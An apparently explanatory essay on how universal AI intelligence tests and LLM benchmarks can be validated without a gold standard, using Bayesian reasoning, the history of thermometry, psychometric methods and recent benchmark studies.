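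Such an attempt has to be fair. Vigna describes a secure generator that encrypts the numbers k, k + 1, k + 2, ... with a secret key. Anyone with the key can decrypt the output and see that it is just consecutive numbers, but Vigna regards a test that uses the key as cheating. Similarly, a programmer who knew which programs an AIQ tester had sampled could write an agent that stores the best actions for each. Its high score would show that the questions had leaked, but would be little evidence about what AIQ measures when they haven't.

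A flaw in an intelligence test may matter even if nobody can detect it. The mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr argued the opposite about randomness. He held that a sequence behaves like a random one, and should be defined as random, if no effective process reveals that it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people do not normally treat good evidence for a property as the property itself. This objection is even stronger for intelligence tests, which have been put through far fewer checks than random number generators have.

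Theorems also support Martin-Löf's definition by showing that statistical tests, the failure of betting strategies and the impossibility of compression all define the same class of random sequences. No comparable theorem shows that Υ and Chollet's learning efficiency classify the same agents as intelligent, and examples such as Block's lookup table suggest that they do not.

### What one passed check is worth

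A learning agent should outscore a random one if a test measures intelligence. It should also do so if the test measures only skill at learning short repeating patterns, so this result hardly helps to decide between the two. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the point exact:

odds after a pass = odds before × (probability of a pass if the test measures intelligence ÷ probability of a pass if it measures the rival)

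Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however reliably the test passes.

The table uses invented numbers to compare weak and strong checks. It assumes that the test measures either intelligence or pattern learning, and that the two are equally likely at the start. The test would pass a weak check with probability 0.95 if it measures intelligence and 0.90 if it measures pattern learning. For a strong check, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.20. The checks are independent, meaning that once we know what the test measures, the result of one check gives no information about the next.

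| Result | Probability if the test measures intelligence | Probability if it measures pattern learning | Chance that it measures intelligence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes ten weak checks | 0.60 | 0.35 | 63% |
| Passes one strong check | 0.95 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Passes nine weak checks and fails one | 0.32 | 0.39 | 45% |
| Fails one strong check | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% |

It would take 29 passes on weak checks to match the evidence from one pass on a strong check. If one of ten weak checks fails, the failure cancels all the evidence from the nine passes.

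A consistency check is strong when a rival explanation of the scores predicts a different result. If a test measured only how well agents learn short patterns, letting an agent plan more should barely change its score. MC-AIXI's score rose with more planning, which is therefore better evidence against this explanation than another learning agent outscoring the random agent would be.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would probably have exposed the claim's flaws if it had any. The strong check is a more severe test than the ten weak ones together. If the intelligence test really measured pattern learning, the strong check would have had an 80 percent chance of exposing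 this, and the ten weak checks a 65 percent chance.

The two approaches can give different impressions when there are many weak checks. A test of pattern learning would pass all thirty weak checks only about 4 percent of the time, which makes thirty passes look like a severe test. But a real intelligence test would pass all thirty only 21 percent of the time, so Bayes's theorem gives an 83 percent chance that the test measures intelligence, about the same as after one strong check. When checks are weak, we therefore need to know how often a good test would fail them as well as how often a bad one would.

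Both calculations depend on which rival explanation we consider. The random agent's score of zero on AIQ is evidence against a software fault, but not against the explanation that AIQ measures pattern learning, since the agent would also score zero on a test of pattern learning.

Leaving out rival explanations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a third possibility is that the test measures raw computing power, and that such a test would also pass the strong check with probability 0.95. If the three possibilities start out equally likely, passing the check raises the probability that the test measures intelligence from 33 percent to only 45 percent. A new kind of test may well have rival explanations that nobody has thought of, and no one can say how likely the test would be to pass if one of them were true.

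If designers adjust their test until it passes a check, the likelihood ratio for that check is 1, because the test would have passed regardless of what it measured.

### Checks that share a weakness

The 63 percent figure for ten weak checks assumes that the checks are independent. Real checks often share an assumption, a piece of software or a set of agents. When they do, a test that passes the first check for the wrong reason will probably pass the others for the same reason.

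In the invented example, passing two independent strong checks raises the probability that the test measures intelligence from 50 to 96 percent. The second check adds much less if it is only a slight variation on the first. Suppose that, after passing the first check, a test of pattern learning has a 90 percent chance of passing the second, and an intelligence test has a 98 percent chance. Passing the first check raises the probability from 50 to 83 percent, and passing the second raises it only to 84 percent.

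Legg and Veness's changes to the settings of AIQ look more like the second case, since every version used BF programs. If BF produces environments that favour some narrow skill, all the versions would probably favour it. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they say testers will need to try further reference machines to understand the problem better. A test written in a very different language would be a more independent check, because a bias specific to BF would probably not appear in it.

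Counting every comparison in a ranking can also exaggerate the evidence. When a test ranks six agents as expected, all 15 pairs are in the expected order, but the five comparisons between neighbours determine the other ten. For example, if the first agent outscores the second and the second outscores the third, the first must outscore the third. Even the five comparisons between neighbours are not fully independent if the agents share most of their code, as different versions of Q-learning do.

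Legg and Veness wanted a suite of tests that each emphasise a different measurable aspect of intelligence. Consistency checks would benefit from the same variety. Testing ten more reinforcement learning programs would probably add less evidence than testing a few crows or people, because animals and people differ from those programs in almost every way that could hide a fault in the test.

### Rankings that no weighting could change

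An expected-order check can be weak because an agent that does better than another in every environment is mathematically guaranteed a higher total, whatever positive weights the tester uses.

Consider an invented test with only three environments, a coin game, a maze and a bargaining game, and five agents whose rewards are as follows:

| Agent | Coin game | Maze | Bargaining | Score with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Score with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
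|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beginner | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| All-rounder | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Coin player | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Bargainer | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

Suppose the designer uses the first set of weights and checks the test on Idle, Beginner and All-rounder. The three come out in the expected order, but they would do so with any positive weights, because each does better than the one before in all three environments. The check could reveal an arithmetic mistake or unsuitable environments, but it cannot support the choice of weights.

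The first set of weights puts the coin player well ahead of the bargainer, but the second puts the bargainer above both the coin player and the all-rounder. The designer needs an independent reason to prefer one set, but people have no clear shared judgement about which of the two specialists is more intelligent. The rankings people do agree on may not help either, because they may be the same under both sets, and people may disagree about the rankings that depend most on the weights.

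Legg and Hutter's ranking of simple agents has a similar weakness. They argue that the basic learner does better than the random agent in almost all environments, so a very wide range of weightings would rank the learner higher.

The comparison between the basic learner and Deep Blue is more informative, because each agent does better than the other at something. Suppose, to simplify, that Deep Blue earns 1 at chess and nothing elsewhere, while the basic learner earns nothing at chess and an average of 0.1 everywhere else. Deep Blue would then score higher only if chess had more than 1/11, or about 9 percent, of the total weight. Anyone who is confident that the basic learner has more general intelligence can use the comparison to reject such weightings. But chess weights of 5 percent and 2^(−1000) both give the expected order, so common judgement about Deep Blue sets only a loose upper limit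 on the weight of chess.

A designer could combine many comparisons of this kind, each excluding some weightings. The agents compared would need different strengths, and people would have to agree on the answers for reasons independent of the test. There are probably too few such cases to determine the weights of infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor to set those weights, and the checks on simple agents cannot show whether that choice was right.

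### When the winner comes from the theory

Another problem is that MC-AIXI's first place in the long AIQ runs doesn't show that Υ is a good definition of intelligence. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, which has the highest possible Υ by construction, and AIQ approximates Υ. We should therefore expect MC-AIXI to score well on AIQ whether or not the definition is good. The result is evidence that AIQ implements Υ competently.

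MC-AIXI's success supports the claim that AIQ estimates Υ well, because a badly sampled or faulty test might well have ranked it lower. The same result barely supports the claim that Υ measures intelligence. The likelihood ratio for that claim is close to 1, because an agent designed to approximate the best possible score should do well whether the score represents intelligence or something else.

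The reasoning is not fully circular, because MC-AIXI's designers did not build it around BF programs. It could have done badly, and it did lose its lead in short episodes. Legg and Veness also expected that very powerful agents such as AIXI would score highly on any reference machine if they could first train on sample environments. Testers could check for a similar effect in MC-AIXI by training it on environments from several unrelated languages and then testing it on new ones. Success on all of them would show that its high score did not depend on a lucky match between the agent and BF.

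Even that would only show that MC-AIXI collects rewards well in many kinds of program. To use its ranking as evidence that AIQ measures intelligence, a tester would need a reason other than the theory to believe that MC-AIXI is more intelligent than Q-learning. For example, MC-AIXI might solve practical problems that people chose without considering algorithmic complexity and already think require intelligence.

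### Thermometers without a standard

The strongest argument for consistency checks comes from the history of temperature measurement. Scientists long had no gold standard for temperature, but they still made real progress by comparing thermometers with one another. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes this history in detail in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on each instrument and divided the space between into equal degrees. But thermometers with different fluids, such as alcohol and mercury, gave different readings halfway along the scale. To find out which fluid expanded evenly with temperature, an experimenter already needed to know the true temperature.

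In the 1770s, Jean-André De Luc mixed hot and cold water to compare thermometer liquids without a trusted thermometer. He reasoned that equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points should reach a temperature exactly halfway between. Mercury came closest to the calculated values, and De Luc took this as evidence in its favour. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat. Nobody had established this independently, so the result supported mercury only if the assumption was true.

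In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault took a more cautious approach. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other, since a type that gives two different readings for the same temperature cannot be right both times. All thermometers agree at the freezing and boiling points of water because their makers set them that way, so he compared them at other temperatures. At around 300 °C, mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when filled with air at different densities. Regnault therefore preferred air, but he didn't claim that agreement proved it accurate, since all the air thermometers could have shared the same error.

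The theory that eventually justified this choice came from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had worked in Regnault's laboratory. Thomson defined temperature by what an ideal heat engine would do, without reference to any particular fluid. On the version of his scale that physicists still use, the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio of the heat such an engine takes in at the higher one to the heat it gives out at the lower one. If it takes in 400 joules and gives out 300, the temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. No one can build an ideal engine, but Thomson and James Joule measured how much real gases cooled when forced through a porous plug. From this they estimated how far air thermometers differed from the new scale, and found that the corrections were small.

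Regnault's method lets designers reject some intelligence tests without knowing any agent's true intelligence. If AIQ gave very different rankings with two equally natural programming languages, it would have the same defect as mercury thermometers, whose readings vary with the kind of glass. Regnault's example also shows that agreement built into a test is not evidence for it. A random agent scores zero by design, just as thermometers agree at the freezing point because their makers calibrate them there.

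Regnault could assume that two thermometers in one well-stirred bath were measuring the same thing, because such a bath has one temperature throughout. There was evidence for this that did not depend on choosing the correct scale. Bodies left in contact stop warming and cooling each other, and even a crude thermometer then gives the same reading for both. No similar evidence shows that a person, a crow and a language model each have a single amount of intelligence for different tests to measure.

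Intelligence also has no counterpart to Kelvin's scale. Early temperature scales depended on the choice of fluid until Kelvin's theory removed that dependence, but Υ still depends on the choice of reference machine.

In Chang's account, scientists developed thermometers by starting from an imperfect standard, using it to build a better one, and then correcting the first. If universal tests develop the same way, an expected-order check covers only the first step, which is agreement with the starting standard.

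### Systems with uneven abilities

Expected-order checks are often unusable for today's AI systems because there is no expected order to check against. Legg and Hutter admit that for agents more complex than the simple ones they ranked, it is usually difficult to establish by theory which has the higher Υ. Common judgement is no more help when a system is brilliant at one kind of task and unreliable at another that looks much easier.

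*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this unevenness in 18 models, using 544 questions that require no expertise. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The paper contrasts failures on such questions with leading models' abilities in mathematics, including work that contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics.

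The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions come in families of four closely related variants, and models were also scored on whether they were right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The same five models averaged 85.8 percent by that standard. Some of the other models were far less consistent. Across all 18, the gap between being able to solve a family and solving it reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols.

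The exam does not show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for weak spots. They built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, and they favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. *HumanSightBench* (2026) instead argues that researchers should establish, independently of how models perform, that people can solve a visual task. Its 2,876 questions cover seven kinds of visual task that are easy for people, and models showed consistent weaknesses on them too. The unevenness is therefore unlikely to be just a product of how Kelly and colleagues chose their questions.

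Some models can also do well on tasks that people find hard, and the order of difficulty can differ between people and models. *ARCH-B* (2026) tests the understanding of buildings, for example by asking which floor plan matches an image. People scored 35 percent on its four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25 percent. The kinds of question that were relatively easy for people differed from those that were relatively easy for the 25 models. A tester therefore cannot assume that an agent that succeeds at tasks people find hard will also succeed at tasks they find easy.

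Common judgement does not settle whether a more consistent model should rank above one with a higher average score. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions ten times. The steady model always gets the same 90 right and the same 10 wrong, while the variable model has a 92 percent chance of being right each time it answers a question. The variable model ranks first by average reward. But it gets all ten tries right on only about 43 questions, compared with 90 for the steady model, so the steady model ranks first if the test requires perfect consistency.

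Υ depends partly on consistency, because in some of its environments a single mistake ends all further reward. The weight of those environments, and so the importance of consistency, depends on the reference machine. People who disagree about which of the two models is more intelligent cannot use their judgement to check whether that weight is right.

Success with simpler agents does not remove this difficulty. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the temperature of kilns that were far too hot for a mercury thermometer. He used pieces of clay that shrank as they got hotter, and converted their shrinkage to degrees Fahrenheit using measurements at lower temperatures. His method put the melting point of cast iron at almost 18,000 °F, when it is actually about 2,200 °F. Nobody could have found the error by checking the clay only at temperatures that ordinary thermometers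 could reach, and it became clear only when scientists measured the same high temperatures by other methods.

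## Agreement between tests and prediction of new results

Other methods of measuring temperature corrected Wedgwood's results, although none of them was perfect. Similarly, if several universal intelligence tests with different flaws agree about an agent, their agreement might make up for the missing gold standard. Under certain assumptions about what causes the scores, statisticians can even work out how often each test is wrong without knowing the truth. Researchers still need a theory to justify those assumptions.

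### Agreement on the right things

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking both that tests of the same trait agree (convergent validity) and that tests of different traits agree less (discriminant validity). To do this, a researcher measures several traits by several methods and compares all the correlations.

Suppose a school measures its pupils' memory and reasoning, each with a written test and with a teacher's rating. These correlations are invented:

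| Comparison | Same trait? | Same method? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory test and memory rating | Yes | No | 0.50 |
| Reasoning test and reasoning rating | Yes | No | 0.45 |
| Memory test and reasoning test | No | Yes | 0.40 |
| Memory rating and reasoning rating | No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Test of one trait and rating of the other | No | No | 0.35 |

The first two rows look encouraging, but the teachers' two ratings agree with each other much more than either agrees with the test of the same trait. The teachers probably formed one overall impression of each pupil and used it for both ratings.

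Many IQ tests include letter series like those in the C-test, which may explain part of the correlation between them. Discriminant validity is harder to check for a universal test, because intelligence in the broad sense helps with almost everything. A designer can still name things that should not affect the score, such as whether the agent picks an answer from a list or writes its own.

### Finding error rates without knowing the truth

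In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter published a method for estimating the error rates of two pass/fail tests and applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis. The method requires two groups of subjects, and the property being tested for must be more common in one group than in the other.

Suppose researchers have two tests, A and B, of whether a program can learn a new rule from examples. They give both tests to 1,000 recent programs and 1,000 older ones. Nobody knows which programs really have the ability. The invented results are:

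| Result | Recent programs | Older programs |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both tests | 580 | 230 |
| Pass A only | 160 | 110 |
| Pass B only | 100 | 150 |
| Fail both tests | 160 | 510 |

The four counts in each group add up to 1,000, so any three determine the fourth, and the two groups together give six independent frequencies. There are also six unknowns. Two are the share of able programs among the recent programs, p, and the share among the older ones, q. The other four are the pass rates of able programs and of the rest on each of the two tests.

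Hui and Walter assume that each test has the same error rates in both groups and that the tests' errors are independent. This second assumption means that among programs with the ability, those that pass A are no more likely than the others to pass B, and the same holds among programs without it.

Let a be the pass rate of able programs on test A minus that of other programs, and let b be the same difference on test B. In this example, 74 percent of recent programs and 34 percent of older ones pass A, so (p − q)a = 0.40. On B, the figures are 68 and 38 percent, so (p − q)b = 0.30.

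The number of programs that pass both tests supplies the missing information. If the tests were unrelated, 0.74 × 0.68, or 50.32 percent, of the recent programs would pass both. In fact 58 percent do, an excess of 0.0768. For the older programs the excess is 0.23 − 0.34 × 0.38 = 0.1008. If errors are independent, the excess arises only because each group mixes able and other programs, and it equals p(1 − p)ab in the recent group and q(1 − q)ab in the older one. Dividing each excess by 0.40 × 0.30 eliminates a and b:

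p(1 − p) / (p − q)² = 0.64

q(1 − q) / (p − q)² = 0.84

The solution is p = 0.8 and q = 0.3, which gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Test A therefore passes 90 percent of able programs and 10 percent of the others, while test B passes 80 percent and 20 percent. A mirror-image solution also exists, in which both tests pass mainly the programs that lack the ability. Researchers exclude it by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

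### When two tests make the same mistakes

The method can give badly wrong results if the tests share errors. For example, both might use puzzles that some programs saw during training. Suppose the true shares and pass rates stay the same, but programs that wrongly pass one test now tend to pass the other too, and programs that wrongly fail one tend to fail the other. The counts, in the same order as before, might then be 640, 100, 40 and 220 for the recent programs and 290, 50, 90 and 570 for the older ones.

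| Quantity | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Able programs that pass A | 90% | 99% |
| Other programs that pass A | 10% | 1% |
| Able programs that pass B | 80% | 87% |
| Other programs that pass B | 20% | 13% |
| Able programs in the recent group | 80% | 74% |
| Able programs in the older group | 30% | 34% |

Test A now appears almost perfect because B repeats many of its mistakes. This overestimate of A's accuracy is undetectable from the data because the six estimates reproduce the six frequencies exactly.

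A third test would raise the number of independent frequencies to fourteen and the number of unknowns to only eight, so a poor fit could reveal that some assumption was false. But if all three tests detected familiarity with puzzles, the model could fit perfectly even though its estimate of the share of programs that can learn new rules was actually the share familiar with puzzles.

The method also treats the property as all or nothing, but a universal test is supposed to measure degrees of intelligence. If some able programs are much more capable than others, the most capable will tend to pass both tests and the least capable to fail both. The results are then correlated even among able programs, as if the tests shared errors. To defend the independence assumption, researchers need a theory of what the tests measure and what causes their errors.

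### One general ability or many small ones

Tests that give scores instead of a pass or fail raise the same question about causes. The British psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor, g, in 1904 to explain why children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. If g is the only thing the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their correlations with g. For example, two tests that correlate with g at 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate with each other at 0.72.

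The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same pattern can arise without a general factor. He used dice throws to produce artificial test scores from many independent causes. In a simple version, people have 100 small abilities that vary independently and by the same amount from person to person. Each test uses a random selection of these abilities, and a person's score is the sum of their levels in the selected ones.

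Suppose one test uses 81 of the abilities and another uses 64. On average they share about 52. Their correlation is the number of shared abilities divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or about 52/72 = 0.72. A general factor could produce the same correlation. Tests that use 49 and 36 abilities correlate at about 0.42, which is what Spearman's theory predicts for tests that correlate with g at 0.7 and 0.6.

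The mutualism model, in which abilities help each other develop, offers a third explanation. A table of correlations may therefore fit several theories equally well. Which theory is correct matters for a universal test because, if Thomson's account were true of machines, two agents with the same total score might have quite different abilities.

With machines, the pattern of agreement between tests also depends on which machines researchers test. The ADeLe Team, which has developed a different way of evaluating AI, points out that factor analysis can find only abilities in which the subjects differ. If every model in a sample can spell, or none can, spelling will not appear as a factor. The structure of human abilities is fairly stable, but the population of AI models changes every few months, so the factors found in one sample may not appear in the next.

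This may help explain why studies find different numbers of factors. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, contrasts a study that found three factors in 29 models with another that found eight in 60. Zhu adds that the number also depends on the rule researchers use to decide how many factors to keep.

### The influence of size and release date

An early large study found that language models' scores on different tests correlate positively, as people's do. Zhu writes that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on twelve tests across 591 models. The general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns in training. A larger model may do better at everything for many different reasons, so these results do not show that one ability explains the scores.

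In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) examined results on 19 kinds of task from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. In a standard factor analysis, a dominant factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared and was moderately related to model size.

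Kearns concluded that such factors are partly proxies for size, and proposed a model that treats size as a cause of ability. In this model, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41 and 36 percent of the shared variance. But Kearns had also put the scores on a different scale, and a model that used the new scale without size gave almost the same result, 41 and 37 percent. The change of scale therefore seems to explain most of the split, so the number of abilities found in the data can depend on how the scores are scaled.

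Release date has a similar influence. In a July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard, Zhu found a dominant factor that accounted for 74.5 percent of the shared variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on it. Removing the trend with date lowered the factor's share to 59.6 percent, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Because newer models have real improvements, this adjustment also removes some genuine progress.

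### Do benchmarks measure different things?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) report the largest check of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of abilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety properties such as refusing harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was designed to measure and compared the benchmarks' rankings of the models. They excluded eight benchmarks because these barely separated the models or because answer formatting distorted the results.

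Rankings from the ability benchmarks converged but did little to distinguish one ability from another. Two reasoning benchmarks often gave rankings no more alike than those from a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Only summarization was clearly distinct from the other abilities. Among safety benchmarks, even those for the same concept often gave conflicting results. Desai and colleagues do not treat this as proof of poor design, because a concept such as bias may cover several different things.

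In a smaller set of benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did. The formats were multiple choice, written answers that had to match exactly, and written answers graded by a language model. When the researchers grouped the formats into two, grading by a language model and all other scoring, sharing a concept no longer predicted more similar rankings. The teachers' ratings had a similar problem.

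BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, seems to measure something other than its designers intended. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks, "Who is strong?" The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may be reasoning badly. The models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were more similar to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

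The overlap between reasoning and knowledge is consistent with general intelligence, since a strong general factor would make the two hard to separate. Desai and colleagues did not remove such a factor before comparing concepts. The effect of scoring format is more worrying for a universal test, because part of what looks like general ability might come from how testers collect and grade answers.

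Total scores can also hide which questions cause such problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) therefore calls for developers to publish results for every question and presents a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

### Saying in advance which scores should agree

Researchers can learn more from correlations if they first predict which ones should be high. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends writing down a network of expected relationships before designing a benchmark. For reasoning, the network might predict a positive correlation with working memory and none with emotional intelligence. A model that scores very well on the reasoning benchmark but has poor working memory would raise doubts about the benchmark or the network. Freiesleben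 would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

Scores that fit the network would only partly support using human terms such as "reasoning" for language models. Freiesleben takes the initial network from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy, and acknowledges that these abilities may be related differently in language models. A universal test would need a network that also applied to crows and robots, and a theory of human abilities cannot supply one.

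Zhu used two different tests to check whether four benchmarks of economically useful work measure something distinct from general test-taking. The data covered 96 configurations of language models, each of which had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular effort setting. Zhu set the criteria for success before the analysis.

To pass the structural test, the four economic benchmarks had to form their own factor after Zhu removed the trend with release date. They failed because the analysis supported only one factor. In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. An average of the other scores explained 77 percent of the variance in the hidden ones. Three factors explained 81 percent, so the predictive test suggested that one overall score leaves out some information.

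The two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect a second factor only if it is fairly strong, whereas the predictive test can detect a small improvement in forecasts. The improvement appeared with linear methods but not with methods based on decision trees. The three factors also predicted most of the eight other benchmarks better, so the result suggests that one score misses something about the whole collection, but it does not show that economic work requires a separate ability.

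### Forecasting success on unseen tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They define 18 kinds of demand in advance and rate each question on all of them, rather than inferring abilities from correlations. Eleven of the demands concern abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five concern areas of knowledge, and two concern how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

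A language model rates the questions on each scale using written descriptions of levels from 0 to 5 and above. In one question, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would get half the questions right. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands level 4, even if it has far more knowledge than the question requires. Unlike a factor score, this estimate of ability does not depend on which other models the researchers tested.

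The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and gave them to 15 language models. For each model, they trained a statistical program to forecast success from the ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer was to guess. They scored the forecasts by how often a question the model answered correctly had a higher forecast than one it got wrong. Random forecasts would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts 1.

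The forecasts averaged 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks the program had not seen in training, and 0.75 for unseen benchmarks. Forecasts based only on a model's average benchmark score would be the same for every question on that benchmark and would score 0.5. The tested models included GPT-4o and o1, which are no longer current, so their ability levels are out of date. But the forecasting results are still good evidence that the ratings capture something that affects success.

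Even without correlations, the ratings can show what a benchmark demands. For example, one benchmark of civil service questions was meant to measure logical reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions also made considerable demands on most of the other scales, so a low score could have many causes.

### Taking the list of abilities from human psychology

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also choose the abilities they test in advance, but take them from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Their score gives equal weight to ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Both scored 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

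The theory gives these scores a clearer meaning than a general factor from a leaderboard would have. But psychologists derived it from correlations among human test scores, so it makes humans the standard, which a universal test is supposed to avoid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the theory's success with people cannot show whether the adapted tests measure the same properties in machines.

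Hendrycks and colleagues say that they weighted the abilities in their AGI score equally to give priority to breadth, and that the score does not directly predict automation. With equal weights, a model with full marks on nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would score 90 percent, although a person unable to form new memories would struggle to live alone. ADeLe has stronger evidence that its ratings forecast success on new tasks, while the AGI score is more closely connected to an established theory of human abilities.

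### How far a prediction carries

A successful forecast also doesn't establish how far the result extends. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. This fits equally well with the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are "grue", meaning green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The observations don't show which claim to use for the next emerald.

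The AIQ test raises the same problem, because a high score might show skill at learning in general or only at learning from BF programs. Reynolds calls an extension from observed to unobserved cases projectible if there is good reason to accept it. Whether there is good reason depends on the particular extension, so the same score may support a claim about similar programs but provide little support for one about practical problems.

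Combining studies may still leave serious errors undetected. Reynolds imagines two studies. In the first, a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when testers supply the relevant documents. In the second, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in drafts from a product that searches for documents itself. Together, these results would not show that the lawyers' final memos are reliable. If the search misses an important case in 20 percent of requests, a fifth of the memos could contain a serious error that neither study would detect.

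Even results from studies of the same systems and tasks may not be safe to combine. Suppose one study finds that systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer faulty drafts, and another finds that lawyers catch 90 percent of faults on average. The best systems may make mistakes that are unusually hard to spot, so lawyers would catch a smaller share of them. Combining the two averages would then make those systems' final work look better than it is.

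A law firm could avoid the problem by testing the complete product on the firm's own requests. A good result could justify using the product for those requests, even if the firm still didn't know whether the underlying model has general legal reasoning ability.

### Useful predictors that are not intelligence

Something can predict success well without being intelligence. In Zhu's study, a model's release timing and scale explained about 46 percent of the variance in economic benchmark scores. A buyer could use them to make a reasonable forecast.

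ADeLe's forecasts are more informative, but they draw on more than the tested model's abilities. They also use the amount of work in a question and the chance of guessing the answer. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of each question, without ability scales. It also averaged 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it did slightly worse than ADeLe on unseen tasks (0.79 against 0.81) and much worse on unseen benchmarks. ADeLe's advantage there is some evidence that its scales capture more general features of tasks.

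That advantage does not show that ADeLe divides intelligence up correctly, because other lists of abilities could predict about equally well. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the dimensions predicted almost as well as the full set, and the ADeLe Team say the initial choice of categories matters little as long as researchers build predictive models from them.

Forecasts would be stronger evidence about intelligence if they could rule out such rival explanations. For example, researchers could use a universal test to forecast how quickly a robot, a game-playing program and a crow would each learn an unfamiliar task. Familiarity with benchmark questions could not explain accurate forecasts for all three. The AI studies described here compared only language models, so they provide no evidence that one score would mean the same thing for such different agents.
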